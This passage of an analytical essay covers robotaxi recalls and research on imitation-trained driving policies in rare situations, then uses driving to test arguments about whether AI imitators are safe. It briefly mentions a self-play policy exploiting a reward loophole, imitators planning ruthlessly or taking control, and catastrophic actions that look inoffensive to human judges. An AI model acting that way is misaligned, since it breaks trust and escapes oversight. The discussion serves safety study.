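Waymo had installed its fix in every affected car by 17 November 2025, so the car in the January incident was running the new software. Reports of other incidents continued. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin, and asked whether the company had stopped operating its cars while children travel to and from school, as the letter requested.

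On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. The agency said that most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the fix, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Waymo replied that it had not received a school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

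Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the fix may still have worked fairly well. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. Almost a year then passed before the query, including some nine months of school. If NHTSA knew of 100 incidents, for example, with 40 in the two months before the fix and 60 in the nine school months after it, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than seven. The rate per mile would have fallen further if Waymo's cars were driving more by then. It is equally possible that the real rate did not fall at all. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has not published the total.

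The causes may also have changed. The January incident came from a remote assistant's mistake, which no correction to the car's priorities would have prevented. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, which will matter more than how many there were. The fix failed if the cars still move off because their software classifies them as blocking the bus. If each incident instead has a different cause, school buses present a range of rare situations, of which Waymo has so far fixed one.

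### Closed freeways and flood water

Two recalls from 2026 involve situations closer to the long tail. In April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

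A human demonstrator would have turned away at the closed ramps in Phoenix. The Bay Area events are harder to judge, because the filing does not describe the other hazards, and a person might also drive between cones to avoid something worse. Construction zones seem to be difficult partly because they vary so much, which was also a problem in simulation, where PlanT 2.0 depended on the usual arrangement of cones.

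All 13 events happened on three dates. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next one to arrive. The 13 events are therefore weaker evidence about how often closures cause trouble than 13 events at separate closures would be. Shared software also makes a rare situation more dangerous for a fleet than for the same number of human drivers, who would not all make the same mistake.

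Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. The new software is better at recognising construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. This is similar to slowing down in unfamiliar scenes, which the policies in Fail2Drive failed to do. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The flood recall followed an event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but did not respond adequately. Similarly, in ReactBench-AD, models identified the need to stop but planned to brake too weakly. The comparison with human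 drivers is less clear here, because people also misjudge the depth of flood water. A careful driver would have stopped, but recordings of ordinary drivers in a flood might include some who did not.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles that uses weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that are likely to flood. The interim remedy does not change how the cars respond to floods, and the permanent remedy was still in development in May. Avoiding these roads lowers the share of driving that involves rare situations but leaves the failure ratio as it was. The temporary withdrawal from freeways had the same effect. A robotaxi company can restrict its cars in this way because it decides where and when they drive, while Tesla has less control over where its customers use FSD.

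### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries. Most near-crashes are sudden emergencies of this kind, but none of the recalls concerns one.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car had been cautious enough for a street with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Nothing in it suggests that the car reacted wrongly once the child appeared. A human driver might have hit the child too, perhaps at a higher speed, while another might already have been crawling past the SUV. The difference depends on how people drive in the minute before an emergency. Behaviour cloning has far more data on that than on the emergency itself, although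 the drivers it copies may not be careful either.

### What incident counts leave out

Even a complete list of these incidents would not show how concentrated failures are in rare situations. Calculating the failure ratio also requires separate counts of rare and routine encounters, but the published documents contain only failures and, at best, total mileage.

Supervising drivers also skew crash records, because when a Tesla driver brakes in time, the software's mistake usually leaves no trace in them. Drivers have a better chance of correcting a slow drift than a sudden swerve. Suppose FSD makes 1,000 errors in routine driving and 20 in rare, sudden situations, and that drivers catch 99% of the first kind but only half of the second. Ten of each would end in crashes, so the rare situations would account for half of the recorded crashes but only about 2% of the errors. NHTSA's concern about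 the traffic violations is partly that some drivers had little warning or opportunity to intervene.

The agency is more likely to investigate failures that recur, because a defect case usually needs a pattern, such as several cars running red lights at the same intersection. A failure that happens once, in circumstances that never recur, may produce a single crash report and no investigation. The long tail consists largely of such failures, so the red-light and school-bus cases in the agency's files do not prove that routine failures outnumber rare ones.

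Which failures become public depends on reporting rules and on whether someone was filming. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, and NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case through the media. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that record cars passing its stop arm. In a city without such cameras, the same violation might be recorded only in Waymo's logs. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

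### Robotaxis and human drivers per mile

Crash rates avoid some of these problems because they include the miles on which nothing went wrong. Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The pedestrian figure matches the statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that injury crashes with pedestrians are 12 times rarer.

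These figures limit how much harm Waymo's cars can have caused in rare situations. If the cars have serious crashes at 9% of the human rate, their serious crashes in rare situations cannot exceed 9% of all the serious crashes human drivers would have over the same distance, even if every one of the cars' crashes happened in a rare situation.

However, these figures give almost no indication of how concentrated the crashes are in rare situations. Suppose that all of Waymo's serious crashes fell within the 0.03% of miles that the company's researchers classed as rare. A rare mile in a Waymo would then be 300 times as dangerous as an average mile with a human driver (0.09 / 0.0003), yet Waymo's overall serious-crash rate would still be 91% lower than that of human drivers. People are also more likely to crash in difficult situations than on an average mile, so a fair test would compare Waymo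 and human drivers in the same situations. Even an overall comparison of death rates requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

The comparison comes from Waymo and depends on how the company matched human driving to its own. Its cars stay within chosen areas and, since the flood recall, avoid some roads in bad weather, so the human benchmark has to exclude the same roads and conditions. Under-reporting of human crashes makes Waymo look worse by comparison, because most crashes in the 100-Car study were not reported to the police, whereas a robotaxi's sensors can record even light contact. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, so this problem affects the 91% figure less than it would affect a comparison of all crashes.

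Crash rates for Tesla's supervised system, FSD, can't provide an equivalent figure for the software alone, because they reflect both the software and the attentive driver. Tesla's robotaxis could provide one once they have driven enough miles without anyone supervising. NHTSA estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis when the agency opened the school-zone case in October 2026.

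## Trials of remedies and what they reveal about the cause

Crash reports rarely show why a policy failed. Trials of remedies can give better evidence because researchers can change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. If policies fail because the demonstrations lack certain states, adding artificial examples of those states should help. If the examples exist but have too little influence on training, giving them more weight should be enough. If the loss doesn't account for danger, adding a collision penalty should help even with the same recordings. Most remedies combine several of these changes, so researchers can often learn more about the cause from the partial versions they train for comparison than from the finished system.

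### ChauffeurNet and invented mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained an object-based planner at Waymo on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. The planner receives top-down drawings of the road, the traffic lights, the route and other road users, and plans two seconds ahead.

The recordings contained no collisions, so the team created examples of mistakes. They took a recorded path, kept its start and end, shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre and rotated it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the new midpoint to give the planner an example of returning to its lane. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road. The team kept them because they had also added penalties for predicted collisions and off-road driving, which would have almost nothing to correct if the planner imitated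 only drivers who never crash.

This caused a conflict, because the imitation loss rewarded the planner for copying altered paths that ended in a collision. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried two ways of weakening imitation. They tested five versions, each in 20 variations of a scene:

| Version | Training | Recovered from a displaced start | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only, with past motion hidden in half the examples | 0% | About half |
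| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | At least half | About half |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties | At least half | About half |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | 100% | About half |
| M4 | M2 with imitation switched off in a random half of the examples | 100% | 10% |

All five versions coped with stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following, so the failures were concentrated in the less common situations.

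The tests that started the car at an odd position or angle in its lane support the diagnosis that the policy fails in states missing from its training data. Training on altered paths alone raised recovery from none of these starts to at least half. However, the altered paths also put the car at an odd position or angle in its lane, so the test closely resembles the training.

The parked-car results are harder to explain by missing states. The altered paths and penalties made little difference until the team switched imitation off for half the examples, in M4. This suggests that imitation had been outweighing the penalties, but M3 gave imitation the same average weight and did not improve. The 10% crash rate is only two crashes in 20 runs, and some runs were at speeds that may have left no time to steer round the car. When the planner approached a slow car, M3 did better than M4, which twice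 tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

In an open-loop test on 10,000 examples, M0 stayed closer to the recorded paths than M4 did, although M4 drove much better. M4 also drove a real car. Bansal and colleagues still considered it weaker than conventional motion planning, and found that it could be too aggressive in new and rare situations. They suggested exploring such situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

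### Giving difficult driving more weight

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), from another Waymo team, changed only which recordings the policy trained on. The team had more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over five million 10-second segments. In a random sample, about half the segments had no other moving road user. The team ranked the segments with the kind of difficulty model used in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, then trained policies that combine behaviour cloning with MGAIL and tested them on 20,000 unselected segments.

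| Training segments | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% |
| 10%, shifting gradually towards hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Ten times as much ordinary driving made no clear difference, but selecting the training examples better did. The schedule that worked best overall began with equal shares of every difficulty level and gradually shifted until about a third of the examples came from the hardest tenth. Policies trained more heavily on hard segments had fewer collisions there but did no better, and sometimes worse, in easy ones.

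These results support the weighting diagnosis, but the effect is modest. The gradual schedule reduced collisions by 14% and all failures by 12% compared with training on everything.

A further experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of weight. The team sampled more often from whichever tenth of the data had the highest loss at the time, and collisions fell to 1.06%. When they also scaled down the loss on the oversampled segments, so that each difficulty level counted as much as in ordinary training, collisions rose to 1.99%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the extra weight and not from seeing hard segments more often. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the corrected version did worse than ordinary training, and the correction may have made learning less stable.

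Weighting had a much larger effect in Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, which used offline reinforcement learning. This method learns from a fixed set of recordings, as imitation does, but uses a reward to judge the actions in them. With uniform sampling, the policy collided in 16.0% of test scenarios. Three ways of choosing which moments to sample more often all helped:

- Hand-written signs of danger, such as sudden braking or another vehicle on a converging course, reduced collisions to 8.0%.
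- Sampling by how rarely drivers took the recorded action reduced them to 6.5%.
- Sampling by disagreement among five small imitation-trained models reduced them to 5.5%.

Guillen-Perez reports 1,000 test scenarios, but every percentage given for collisions and other failures is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests there were 200. In that case, collisions would have fallen from 32 to 11. That is still a large effect, but the starting policy was poor and already had a reward for keeping away from other vehicles, so the result may apply less well to pure imitation.

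### Learning from failed driving

A policy can also learn from its own failures. Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, did this at Huawei with a planner that chooses from a list of candidate paths. Imitation training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the expert's path. The new method works as follows:

1. The trained planner drives through 12-second scenes while other road users repeat their recorded movements.
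2. If it crashes, leaves the road, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck, the researchers save every state from that scene.
3. For each saved state, software checks all the candidate paths against the recorded future and marks the valid ones.
4. Training raises the combined probability of the valid paths, while imitation continues on the expert's recordings so that the planner does not forget them.

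No expert has to label the failures, as one would in DAgger. The team tested the planner on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive with exact object positions:

| Training | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 48.7% |
| Validity loss on the expert's states | 49.2% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 60.4% |
| Validity loss on the planner's failures | 72.3% |
| The expert program itself | 84.3% |

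The second row is the most useful for diagnosis. A loss that distinguishes safe paths from unsafe ones added only half a percentage point on the expert's states, but it closed about two-thirds of the gap to the expert on states from the planner's own failures. A loss that doesn't make this distinction can't be the whole problem, since replacing it achieved so little without new states. ChauffeurNet's parked-car test suggests that the loss still matters, because new states achieved little there while imitation dominated the loss.

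Longer training does not explain the gain, since the imitation baseline trained for slightly more steps. But Arasteh and colleagues modelled their training scenes on Bench2Drive, so the planner was trained and tested on much the same kinds of event. Their results don't show whether it would stop at a road blocked in an unfamiliar way.

Another approach gives a planner examples of unsafe paths that look almost right. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a library of about 16,000 paths for ones that averaged 0.3 to 1 metre from the expert's path but scored zero on NAVSIM's safety rules. They found at least one for 85.8% of the training examples. The usual distance-based loss penalises such a path only slightly, even though it may hit something or leave the road. This is strong evidence that the loss measures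 danger poorly, in ordinary scenes as well as rare ones.

Their method, NegWAM, pushes the planner away from these paths. Let a be the distance from the unsafe path to the expert's path, and d the distance from the unsafe path to the planner's. The penalty is

max(0, 0.9a − d)

If the unsafe path is 0.8 metres from the expert's, the planner is penalised for coming within 0.72 metres of the unsafe path, so following the expert exactly incurs no penalty. A second part of the training teaches the network to rank the expert's path above the unsafe ones for the current scene.

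On navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the imitation-trained model scored 37.7 out of 100. More imitation raised the score to 38.2, the distance penalty raised it to 39.1, and both new parts together raised it to 40.4. BeyondDrive, an earlier method of the same kind, reached 38.8 when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it on their model. The gains are small, and the planner was trained on the same criteria it was tested on, because the rules that label paths as unsafe also produce the benchmark's score.

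The planner also improved mainly at staying on the road. On navhard's original scenes, its score for keeping to the drivable area rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while its score for avoiding collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6.

Closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, which was not used for training, compared NegWAM with DriveWAM, the imitation-trained design it builds on. They give little evidence that NegWAM helps in long-tail cases.

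| HUGSIM scenes | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |

The whole improvement came from the easy scenes. Examples of unsafe paths may help a planner recognise where the road ends without teaching it what to do when a scene requires a different manoeuvre. The extra training adds under 1% to computing time on the road, but the underlying model needs about 0.87 seconds for each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres.

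Related methods use the failures differently. *DriveDPO* (2025) combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores and trains the planner to prefer the better of two paths. *RefineDrive* (2026) looks for the smallest change that would make a failed plan safe. It takes candidates from a bank of human paths but rechecks each one in the failed scene, because a path that was safe on one street may cause a crash on another.

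In BC-SAC, a collision penalty reduced failures in the hardest segments but not overall. The policy trained while driving in simulation, so it received the penalty in states its own mistakes had created. This improvement therefore fits both the explanation that demonstrations lack those states and the explanation that imitation ignores danger.

### Generated rare scenes

Once a planner drives fairly well, testing it in recorded traffic produces few emergencies. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains an opponent to create them. Its system, ADV-0, starts with recorded scenes and a model that proposes realistic paths for another road user. The opponent learns to choose paths that lower the driving policy's reward, but a constraint limits how far it can depart from normal traffic. As the policy improves, the opponent searches for new weaknesses.

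The researchers trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, once in recorded traffic and once against ADV-0. They then tested the policies against several kinds of opponent, including some from other research projects. The table gives average crash rates.

| Test traffic | Trained in recorded traffic | Trained against ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 28.9% |
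| CAT | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 21.7% |

Because the algorithms and rewards were the same, the difference comes from the scenes. The policies improved about as much against unfamiliar opponents as against the one they had trained with, so they hadn't just learned to handle that opponent. They also had fewer near-misses in dangerous scenes taken from real recordings (63% compared with 90% when the other traffic could react). This is some of the best evidence that missing states are a cause and that practice in one set of emergencies carries over to others.

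However, the transfer has only been shown for one type of emergency. ADV-0 changes how another road user moves, so a policy could do well in all these tests and still drive into a wall of hay bales. The transfer to unfamiliar animals in ReactBench-AD is more encouraging.

Further training with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two planners that had learned by imitation, PlanTF from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART from 39.6% to 30.5%. That training added a reward as well as new scenes, and the published comparison does not separate their effects. Both planners remained somewhat worse than the policies trained by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the planners still recovered poorly from unfamiliar states and reacted late because they plan a whole path before acting on it.

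### Practice without human examples

If human demonstrations limit a policy, one trained without them should do better. In self-play, a policy practises in simulation among copies of itself and learns from rewards, such as one for reaching a destination without a crash. The best-known example is Gigaflow, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025). According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow uses one policy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and gives each copy different settings so that the copies behave differently. *SPACeR* (2025) cites Gigaflow as showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that such policies may act in ways people do not expect.

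Policies cause far fewer collisions when they practise on a wider variety of maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often policies caused a collision when driving among vehicles controlled by IDM, a simple rule-based driver. For policies trained without human demonstrations, the rate fell from 42.8% after practice on 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000, with no further improvement at 50,000. A policy can evidently learn to avoid most collisions without copying anyone's emergency manoeuvres.

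Human demonstrations still helped when there were few maps. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of demonstrations lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%, so the benefit did not simply grow with the amount of human data.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a team that wants to drive a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, reports policies that fell short of Gigaflow's results in two simulators. The policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions. But they ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to make way.

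These failures occur in ordinary driving, where human demonstrations would have helped, so dropping demonstrations can replace one set of failures with another. Almost any recording shows people stopping at stop signs, but a self-play policy learns to stop only if the reward makes stopping worthwhile. Copies of the same policy may also learn to give way to each other in ways that human drivers would not.

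*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, keeps imitation but replaces the human demonstrator with a teacher network. The teacher learns to drive by reinforcement learning, for which the report cites Gigaflow and *CaRL* (2025) as precedents. It starts with random weights and gets rewards for good driving and penalties for serious errors. It receives exact object positions and practises in scenes built from real recordings, with up to 196,608 copies of the simulator running at once on 96 GPUs. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy the paths the teacher would drive.

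This planner scored 94.8 on the original NAVSIM test, the same as the recorded human drivers, and 95.3 with additional simulated data. In the team's comparisons, training on the teacher's paths worked better than training on human ones, provided that the teacher drove towards several goals in each scene. Human recordings offer only one path per scene, so part of the gain may come from the extra variety. The team also trained the part that chooses between candidate paths on NAVSIM's own scoring rules, so a score above the human one shows that the planner satisfies those rules very well but doesn't show that it drives more safely than people.

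DriveZero shows that imitation can work well when the teacher has practised recovering from difficult situations. The planner still depends on human data, because the recordings supply the scenes and goals. If nobody recorded a fully blocked road, the teacher would not practise on one unless someone added it.

### Adding knowledge and reasoning

Many developers attribute long-tail failures to a lack of understanding. In *DiffVLA++*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that conventional end-to-end planners produce physically sensible paths but lack the general knowledge to interpret unusual scenes. Vision-language-action models have more of this knowledge, but they represent three-dimensional space less accurately and can produce paths that a car can't follow. Gao and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of planner and train them to agree on measures of good driving.

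In the results Zhang and colleagues list for navhard, models that reason in language have no clear advantage. They should have one in difficult scenes if missing knowledge were the main cause of failures. DriveVLA-W0, a vision-language-action model, scored 24.4, and DiffusionDrive, which does not use language, scored 24.2. SpanVLA scored 40.1, close to NegWAM's 40.4. The models also differ in their cameras, size and training, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

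Tests that vary only the reasoning are more informative. Removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning made little difference in Seo and Joa's experiment. ReactBench-AD also provides evidence against the diagnosis, at least for sudden obstacles. Its models often named the right action but did not plan it, because they lacked a reliable link from understanding to the planned path.

Knowledge may matter more in scenes where the right action is unclear, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand or a flooded road. Sudden obstacles are a poor test of whether knowledge helps, since almost everyone knows to brake for them.

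### Safety checks while driving

Developers can also leave a planner unchanged and check its plans before the car follows them. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) adds such a check to DiffusionDrive, though it first trains the planner with extra penalties for leaving the road, getting close to other road users and moving jerkily. On the road, the software takes the planner's top-ranked path and generates variations with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions. It adds the planner's second- and third-ranked paths, scores every option against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest.

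In 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the number of plans that scored zero fell from 653 to 340. Sural and Rajkumar call these catastrophic failures, which include collisions, leaving the drivable area and going the wrong way. Most of the drop came from plans that left the drivable area, which fell from 448 to 154. Other failures fell by only 9%, from 205 to 186. NegWAM also improved road-keeping without reducing collisions. Avoiding a collision requires a good prediction of what someone else will do, whereas the edge of the road is fixed on the map.

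The planner did not completely lack the right behaviour in many of these failures, since a small adjustment or one of its own alternatives was often enough to fix them. But changing speed by 5% cannot turn a plan to drive through a blocked road into a stop, so the check would work there only if one of the planner's top three plans already included stopping. The check also needs an accurate map and the car's position to within a fraction of a lane. These may be hardest to guarantee in places such as construction zones, where the map is out of date.

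Hand-written rules can also do the planning. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives exact object positions, scores 56.6 on navhard, well above NegWAM. But it lost more than half its score in interPlan's rare scenes, so rule-based planners have long-tail failures too.

### Slowing down or stopping when unsure

A car could instead slow down, stop or ask for help whenever its policy is uncertain. This would address the failure seen in Fail2Drive, where policies drove on as usual. One way to detect uncertainty is to train several policies on different parts of the data and measure how much their actions differ, as Guillen-Perez did to choose training examples.

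False alarms are the main drawback, because rare situations make up so little of driving. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of rare moments and wrongly reacts to 1% of routine ones. At Waymo's figure of 0.03%, 10,000 moments would include three rare ones, so the detector would give about three correct alarms and 100 false ones. For half its alarms to be correct, it could react to at most about 0.027% of routine moments. Needless stops are also dangerous on a fast road, and a remote assistant who has to handle many of them may sometimes answer wrongly, as in the school-bus incident in Austin.

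Disagreement between policies can also fail as a warning when they have all learned the same habit. If five networks were trained on different parts of the Fail2Drive demonstrations, every obstacle in their training data would still be one that a car can get past. At a fully blocked road, the networks might all plan to keep driving, so a detector that relies on disagreement would give no alarm.

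## What driving suggests about other imitators in rare, high-stakes situations

Whether an uncertain system can stop or ask for help also matters outside driving. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system trained to copy humans should be about as safe as the humans it copies. Language models begin as imitators too, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. Researchers have tested imitation-trained driving policies in many rare and dangerous situations, and the results provide a partial test of this argument.

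### Would a copy of a human be as safe as a human?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the argument to the worst case, human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept everyone's death. A system that took control and then let humanity die would therefore imitate humans terribly. They conclude that an advanced imitator would very likely not do this, because it will probably imitate well.

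Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections. One goes back to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, where Krueger (2019) worried that a flexible network might copy human decisions by reconstructing the planning behind them. In their version, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", and a network that learned the simpler rule might plan far more ruthlessly than any person. They reply that the network has to fit all the recorded behaviour, and that even very careful human planning is easy to distinguish from a plan that starts with taking over the world.

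Driving policies learn rules that fit the demonstrations well but are simpler than the demonstrator's. PlanT 2.0, for example, learned to respond to cones with a fixed swerve. Such rules made the policies cruder drivers than their demonstrators without making them more ruthless planners.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, also argues that there is "zero data on what a human would do" after suddenly gaining total power. An imitator's behaviour in that situation would be a guess, much as it was for the driving policies at a fully blocked road. Some people might use such power badly, and even a perfect copy of someone who did would be dangerous. The commenter still thinks imitation learning is likely to be safe, but only because it seems unlikely to give AI systems that much power.

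Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether copying gives any guarantee. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". But a real system can only approximate a human, and the closest approximation may be a bad one. In his example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds, but the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. It matches the person 5% of the time if it always knocks them over, and never if it always stacks them slowly. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

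An imitator that perceives less than its demonstrator needs to be more cautious, but recordings of the demonstrator contain no examples of that extra caution. Suppose a human driver passing a row of parked cars at 40 km/h notices a child's feet under one of them and brakes in time. A policy whose cameras cannot show the feet should pass at 20 km/h. If no demonstrator ever drove that slowly there, behaviour cloning penalises the safer speed.

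### The objection in three premises

The general objection to relying on imitation has three premises:

1. Training keeps the average error on the demonstrations low, which guarantees little about any particular moment.
2. Catastrophic outcomes depend on decisions in a few rare moments.
3. The training loss does not distinguish these moments from the rest.

If all three are true, an imitator can score very well and still behave disastrously when it matters most. They don't show that it probably will, which would also require its errors to be frequent in those moments.

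Driving supports the first premise, since policies with good open-loop scores have often driven poorly. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's inference from "advanced" to "imitates well". People can easily tell a bad imitation from a human only if they test it in the situations where it imitates badly.

The second premise is true of some tasks and not of others. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Average performance is then enough, because developers can retrain the system on its mistakes before these add up to much. He sets the goal that a system's total loss, compared with a well-behaved one, should grow no faster than

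ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions, and T is the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions then bring only twice the loss, so the average loss per decision halves. The formula is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Road traffic is in between. A fatal crash is irreversible for the victims, but a company can correct its software or take its cars off the road, as Waymo has done, before the damage spreads much further. There would be no time for such corrections with a system that could cause an irreparable disaster. The harm share in driving could still be high, but nobody has measured it, so driving doesn't show whether the second premise is true.

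Driving gives the third premise its most direct support, because the usual loss barely penalises an unsafe path that lies close to the expert's. Driving also suggests a partial answer, since engineers can penalise many of the outcomes they want to avoid, such as collisions. This is harder when people cannot recognise the dangerous action. Christiano warns in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge.

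The evidence on whether errors concentrate in rare situations is mixed. In Waymo's test on recorded driving, behaviour cloning failed at a higher rate in the hardest segments, but nearly all of its failures occurred in other segments.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

One response to the objection is an imitator that acts only when it is confident about what the human would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one and proved limits on how often it asks for help and how far its behaviour can depart from the human's. It chooses each action as follows:

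1. It keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the models that predicted the action well gain weight.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it should take seriously. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
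3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives, and performs the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

The next table applies steps 3 and 4 to two road scenes, with invented probabilities from three models.

| Model | Open road: continue | Brake | Change lane | Blocked road: continue | Brake | Change lane |
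|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Lowest | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

On the open road, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.96, so the imitator asks 4% of the time. At the blocked road, they add up to 0.10, so it asks 90% of the time. An imitator that averaged the three models would never ask and continue into the obstacle more than a third of the time.

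The safety guarantee depends on the true model of the demonstrator being in the set of models the imitator considers plausible. If the imitator initially gave the true model weight w, that model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it stays, the probability that the imitator chooses an action on its own never exceeds the probability that the demonstrator would choose it, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. The imitator therefore never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take.

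Always asking would also achieve this, so the proof has to show that the imitator asks less and less. Let θₜ be the probability that it asks at step t, and let A be the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θₜ³ over an endless run is at most

A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Since this is finite, questions must become rare, although they may never stop entirely.

The main theorem covers whole sequences of events. If a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true model stays in the set. But the numerical bounds are weak. Even in a very easy case, with two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the limit on asking is 120 million, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for about nine months at five decisions a second. Even for a single decision, the bound on bad events is below 100% only if the demonstrator's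 chance of causing the event is far below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

These are worst cases, and a small simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda went much better. The imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate models. In each run, it asked for help with about 490 of roughly 12,000 recommendations, or 4%. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

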